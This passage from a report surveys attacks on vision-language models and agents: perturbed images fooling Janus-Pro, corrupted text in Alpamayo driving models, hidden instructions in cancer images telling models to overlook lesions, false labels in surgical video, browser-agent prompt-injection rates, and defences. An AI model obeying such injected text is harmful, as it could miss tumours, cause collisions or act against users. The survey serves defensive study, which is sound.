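In *DeepSeek on a Trip*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) made slight changes throughout an image so that the vision encoder of DeepSeek's open model Janus-Pro produced vectors like those of a different picture. The altered images still looked much like the originals, with a similarity score of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means identical.

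The researchers asked Janus-Pro general questions about the images, such as what it could see. On everyday photographs, the rate of false answers rose from 1% to 98%. Janus-Pro was already unreliable on computer-generated pictures, where the rate rose from 36% to 85.5%.

The attacker had less control over the content of the false answer. On the everyday photographs, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers fell from 0.68 to 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. Overlap with the answers for the attacker's chosen picture rose from 0.32 to 0.45. In one example, the original photograph showed a cake shaped like a roast turkey, the chosen picture showed cows in a field, and Janus-Pro described the altered photograph as "a group of cows on a plate".

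This method needs the model's weights, which anyone can download for Janus-Pro but not for the leading closed models. Images made for the 7-billion-parameter version also had little effect on the 1-billion version, where overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.47 to 0.42 and overlap with the attacker's choice rose by 0.01. Burbano and colleagues add that small pixel changes often fail in physical settings because of noise and varying conditions. The method is therefore a bigger threat to systems that accept uploaded files than to cars and drones.

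### Corrupted text in a driving model

Driving models also take in text, which speech recognition or other software may garble. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) used misspellings, scrambled words and odd capitals to corrupt the text given to NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, and left the camera images unchanged. The attack requires access to the text channel and is not visual, but it is relevant here because the researchers measured whether the corruption changed the models' written reasoning, their path or both.

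They first tried up to 100 corruptions for each of 195 recorded scenes and counted a scene as a success if any of them worked. They then ran 50 scenes in a simulator, applying one random corruption each time the model planned.

| Result | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes: meaning of the reasoning changed | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Recorded scenes: path error grew by more than a metre | 33.6% | 11.5% |
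| Simulator: reasoning changed, depending on the part measured | 48% to 62% | 40% to 44% |
| Simulator: the car strayed further from the correct route | 72% | 48% |

The corruptions often changed the reasoning with little effect on the path, or the path with little effect on the reasoning. This is further evidence that the two are loosely connected, as ReactBench-AD found when Alpamayo wrote that it should brake and then planned to drive on.

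Changes to the path caused the increase in collisions. In the recorded scenes where corruption worsened Alpamayo 1's path, its collision rate was 15.6%, which was 5.8 points higher than with clean text. Where corruption changed its reasoning, the rate was 0.9 points lower. In the simulator, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 caused three or four extra collisions.

The meaning of the text made little difference. The models largely ignored hostile instructions in clean text, and their average path error even fell slightly. When the text was corrupted, hostile and harmless instructions caused about the same amount of trouble.

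The results for recorded scenes are probably somewhat too high. The researchers compared up to 100 corrupted attempts with the model's response to clean text, but Alpamayo starts its path from random numbers, so some attempts might have differed from that response even without corruption. The simulator results are better evidence because they subtract the deviation that occurred with clean text, though they cover only 50 scenes.

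### Hidden text in medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, with and without added instructions to overlook the disease. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without the instructions and 89% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least affected, but its miss rate rose from 17% to 57%.

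Those averages include attacks that put the instruction in the text prompt instead of the image. In the image attacks, some of the text was tiny or nearly the same shade as its background, so a doctor could easily overlook it. Hiding the text this way hardly reduced the harm for GPT-4o, but low contrast cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate from 58% to 33%. The attacker would need access to the image or the prompt before it reached the model, for example through a malicious browser extension or a disc from an outside clinic.

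A false statement can mislead a model as well as an instruction can. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added a false label, which looked like the output of another detection system, to 100 clips of surgery and colonoscopy. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a needle was still inside the patient.

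| Model | No label | Label in the last frame only | Label throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 59% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 39% | 24% |

Most of the clips had about 750 frames, and a label that appeared in just one of them lowered o4-mini-high's score by 26 points. A surgeon watching the screen would have almost no chance of noticing the label.

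The researchers also asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether there was bleeding. The models often got these assessments wrong too when the video had a false label. That differs from GPT-4o's response to the robot, where it described the danger correctly and then disregarded it. But the bleeding test had only ten clips with visible bleeding, and none of the models is current.

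### Agents on the web in 2026

Anthropic has published figures on how often attacks succeed against agents that work on a screen, with and without extra safeguards around the model. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without the extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed all 200 times.

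If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. It took far more, which suggests that nearly every attack failed in some situations, while attacks in others succeeded quickly. An attacker with several targets can look for the ones that are easier to attack.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported on attacks against its browser agents. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, a reduction of about 98%. Without safeguards, attacks on the older Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 50.7% of attempts.

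Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, finding no successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129). Real attackers, however, deliberately look for something the tests left out. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combines many techniques, but these were already known to work. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 likewise covered known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. The figures also include attacks through ordinary page text, so they don't isolate visual prompt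 injection.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) shows why a model's resistance to known attacks may not last. Earlier visual attacks were far weaker against leading closed models, but a new one made such models produce exact outputs that would amount to harmful actions. Some text attacks that had failed alone also succeeded when combined with a visual attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

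### Harm outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a confirmed case of someone harming a person by deceiving a VLM with a picture. Zhang and colleagues write that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are or what effect they have. By contrast, blind people received wrong medicine names and police responded at Kenwood High School without any attacker being involved.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. Few drones use a VLM to choose a landing site, so there has been little to attack. Successful attacks might also go unrecognised, since an attacker can take a sign down afterwards, and a missed tumour looks the same whether hidden text or an ordinary error caused it. Accidental mistakes are the better-documented danger for now, but that could change as more agents become able to spend money.

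### Defences and how they fail

One defence is to treat text in an image as data, so that the model may report the words on a sign but not follow them as instructions. This is easiest where genuine instructions never arrive through the camera. In an operating theatre, software could check each frame for unexpected text before the model receives it, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and a secure connection would make it harder to alter the video on the way.

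A car has to obey some of the instructions its camera picks up, such as those from stop signs and road workers. Burbano and colleagues point out that ignoring text would remove much of the reason for using a VLM. They also reject a rule that the car should obey only verified people, because the people who will direct traffic can't be identified in advance.

Treating text in images as data rather than instructions doesn't help when the data are false. The markings on the civilian car and the labels on the surgical videos contained no instructions. A model could obey a strict rule against following instructions in images and still identify the car as a police car.

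Cleaning up the text takes little work and can help when the attack depends on how the text is written. Teymoorianfard and colleagues corrected spelling and removed stray characters before the text reached Alpamayo 1, which cut the share of scenes with changed reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. They note that this cleanup wouldn't stop an attacker who adapted to it or one who used the camera.

A second model is a poor check if it reads the same hidden text. Clusmann and colleagues showed the first answer to another copy of the model and told it to look for malicious content, but this didn't protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Instructions to behave ethically did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. A different model might work better against altered pixels, since the images that fooled the larger Janus-Pro had little effect on the smaller one. It offers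 less protection against text on a sign, because any capable model can read it.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest using software to compare a model's observations with its conclusion. This check would have caught the case where GPT-4o warned of a collision and then ordered the robot forward. But it would miss many of the surgical errors, because the false label had changed the model's observations as well as its conclusion.

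A distance sensor is harder to fool with words than a camera, because it would detect the robot in front regardless of the sign on it. Researchers have deceived lidar, which measures distance with lasers, by feeding it false points, but an attacker would have to deceive the camera and the lidar at the same time. Comparing the camera with the distance sensor must also be quick. Li and colleagues warn that a safety check can make even a correct decision useless if it delays the vehicle at a critical moment. A distance sensor also can't distinguish a police car from a civilian one, so the drone would need something like a location signal from the missing car to do that.

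The most dependable defence is to limit what a description can trigger by itself. A drone could use a VLM to rank roofs for landing, but land only where another sensor finds a clear, flat surface. A car could let the VLM slow it down but never override a detected obstacle. Someone with a sign could still stop traffic, which is a nuisance and sometimes dangerous, but usually less dangerous than a car driving into a crossing full of people.

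In October 2024, Anthropic advised running computer-using agents on a separate virtual machine, limiting the data and websites they can reach, and keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks (quoted by Willison). An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, even if a web page deceives the agent. But each limit also prevents the agent from doing something the user may want. As with accidental misreadings, asking the user for approval helps only if the details the user sees come from a source other than the agent.

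Limits on a model's actions don't help when the description is the product, as in a draft radiology report. The hidden text in the cancer images could make a model leave out a tumour, but the tumour is still in the image, and a radiologist who looks can find it.
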